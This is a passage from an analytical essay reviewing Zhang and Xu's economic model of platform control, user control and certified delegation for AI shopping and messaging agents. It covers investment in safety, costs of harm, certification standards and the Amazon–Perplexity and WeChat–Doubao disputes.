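and the same formula holds for the user's own investment. Under platform control, *v* is zero whatever they spend. They expect the platform to take more of the gain once their money is gone, so they spend less to begin with. Economists call this hold-up.

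But most of the problem remains under user control. If the adaptation costs $1.50 and would create $2.40 in value, the provider won't make it under either arrangement, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with two others.

### Why user control leaves too little spent on safety

Automated use can also do harm, such as leaking data, helping fraudsters or overloading servers. In the model the expected cost of this harm falls as the provider invests:

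*K*(*i*) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*)

where ρ₀ is the baseline risk and ρ₁ is the effectiveness of the provider's precautions. The bargaining deducts *K* from the three-way total, and the provider bears a third of it. Suppose a precaution would prevent $0.60 of expected harm and costs $0.30. It is plainly worth taking, but the provider would gain only $0.20 and so doesn't take it. A right to delegate does nothing to correct this.

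Platform control doesn't correct it either. The provider's share of *K* is a third under both arrangements, and because it invests slightly more under user control, harm in the model is slightly lower when users are in charge. This doesn't refute Amazon's safety argument, because in the model the parties always reach a deal and the agent always runs, so the threat of refusal affects only how they divide the money. Amazon did refuse Perplexity and Meta. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of a veto, which is keeping out unsafe agents, and its main cost, which is keeping out useful ones.

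It probably also understates the harm to outsiders. Zhang and Xu include third parties' losses in *K*, but the formula splits all of *K* among the three who bargain, and a stranger whose address leaks is not one of them. If all the harm fell on such strangers, the provider would gain nothing from the $0.30 precaution.

### Switching control on a standard

Under certified delegation, the third arrangement in the model, somebody sets a published limit on expected harm. An agent that meets it gets the access it would have under user control, and the platform can't refuse it merely because it is automated. An agent that fails is subject to platform control and can be turned away. With a limit *K̄*, the provider qualifies if its investment is at least

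(ρ₀/*K̄* − 1) / ρ₁

In practice, the limit would mean requirements such as proof of the user's authorisation, a working way to revoke it, reliable logs, a cap on how fast the agent sends requests, and a plan for when something goes wrong. Tokens that identify both the user and her agent could supply part of the proof of authorisation. Zhang and Xu want certification to be specific to tasks, so that an agent allowed to compare kettles isn't automatically allowed to buy one.

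They simulate the three arrangements with parameter values chosen for illustration, not estimated from Amazon or any other platform. Their welfare figures follow from their equations, but some of the investment, output and safety figures printed with them do not. The first two rows below come from re-solving the equations with the same parameters.

| | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
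|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 2.10 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Expected cost of harm | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Total welfare | 10.90 | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Welfare lost, compared with the ideal | – | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Moving control from the platform to the user recovers only two of the 19.5 percentage points. Certification recovers ten and raises welfare by 1.08 compared with platform control, but only 0.02 of that gain comes from reduced harm. The rest arises because the model has a single kind of investment by the provider, which makes the agent both safer and better at shopping. A strict safety standard therefore also forces the provider to build a more capable agent. A real standard that required audit logs and an honest user-agent string might not make agents better at shopping, and would then raise welfare by much less than the table suggests.

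The provider wouldn't meet the best standard voluntarily, as Zhang and Xu acknowledge. If the other two parties invest as they would under certification, the provider earns about 1.18 by certifying and 1.41 by staying uncertified. Somebody would have to make up the difference, perhaps through a subsidy or lower access fees. The simulation also sets the cost of certification at zero. If testing, monitoring and handling disputes cost more than 0.87, plain user control would be better.

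Other assumptions also change the ranking. In one exercise, Zhang and Xu raise the baseline risk from 0.15 to 0.50 and assume that under user control only 15% of the provider's investment goes into safety. Platform control then beats user control in about 46% of the cases they try. They also report that certified delegation beats both alternatives in 13 of 14 variations of the main model. But according to a note in the paper, the list of variations should be updated "before submission" if it doesn't match the simulation code, so this check looks unfinished.

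### Shopping and private messages

Zhang and Xu apply the model to two stylised disputes, one between Amazon and Perplexity and the other between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. They use the names to represent types of platform and make no factual claims about either case.

An agent in a messaging account may read what the user's friends wrote to her and reply in her name. The friends haven't agreed to either. She can authorise an agent to use her account, but whether she can let it read what others told her in confidence is much less clear. The model represents this with a higher baseline risk, a more important role for the platform, and a reduction in what the user and the agent can achieve without the platform.

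| | Shopping | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed annual value of the market | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| Annual gain from user control over platform control | $0.52 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Further annual gain from certified delegation | $2.80 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Welfare lost under platform control | 20.2% | 17.4% |
| Welfare lost under certified delegation | 9.6% | 11.4% |

The dollar amounts depend on the assumed size of each market, so the comparison between shopping and messaging matters more than the totals. The case for letting users decide is clear for shopping but close to a tie for messaging. I expect the messaging case would be weaker still if the model counted the friends' losses as their own, instead of dividing them among the user, the provider and the platform.

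### Who certifies, and what happens when they are wrong

A platform knows its own systems best, so it could test agents quickly and well, but it could also set a standard that only its own assistant can pass. A government body would have less reason to favour one company's products, though it may be slow to update rules for software that changes every month. When a platform competes with agent providers, as Amazon does, Zhang and Xu prefer independent technical auditors under public oversight. However, an auditor who depends on large providers or platforms for business may not want to disappoint them.

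Any certifier will make mistakes. Suppose 100 agents apply, 80 of them safe, and the certifier misjudges a tenth of the safe agents and a tenth of the unsafe ones. It certifies 72 safe agents and two unsafe ones, and rejects eight safe ones. Demanding more certainty would keep out more unsafe agents but also more safe ones. It also makes the standard stricter than the stated limit. If measurement errors in the model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the certifier wants 90% confidence, a provider has to aim for an expected harm of about 0.024 to meet a limit of 0.0305, which takes a third more investment.

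Wrongly rejected agents need a way to appeal, and platforms need to be able to suspend a certified agent that proves dangerous. Zhang and Xu would allow emergency suspensions if they are temporary and the platform logs its technical reasons. The speed of appeals matters to users, because if an agent stops working on the last day of a sale, a successful appeal three weeks later doesn't get its user the sale price.

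Even a standard set in good faith can keep out small competitors. If certification costs $200,000, a provider with a million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $20. A provider that needed separate approval from 30 platforms would pay that cost 30 times, so platforms have a good reason to share a standard.

The model is little help in judging whether platforms would abuse certification. In the simulation, the platform earns 4.47 under certified delegation and 4.44 under its own control, so it has no reason to resist certification as long as someone else compensates the provider. But the model leaves out advertising revenue and platform-owned shopping assistants, which are the motives Perplexity alleges.

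Amazon's objections to Muse show how a certifier might separate safety concerns from competitive ones. A standard can properly cover whether an agent identifies itself and how it stores login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords, and an auditor could check that claim. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. The recommendations may be worse as a result, but customers can judge that for themselves and stop using the agent. Under certified delegation, this objection wouldn't justify refusing the agent access.

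Comet would probably have failed such a standard as long as it didn't disclose that an agent was at work. Once it disclosed this and met the other requirements, Amazon would have had to give it access.
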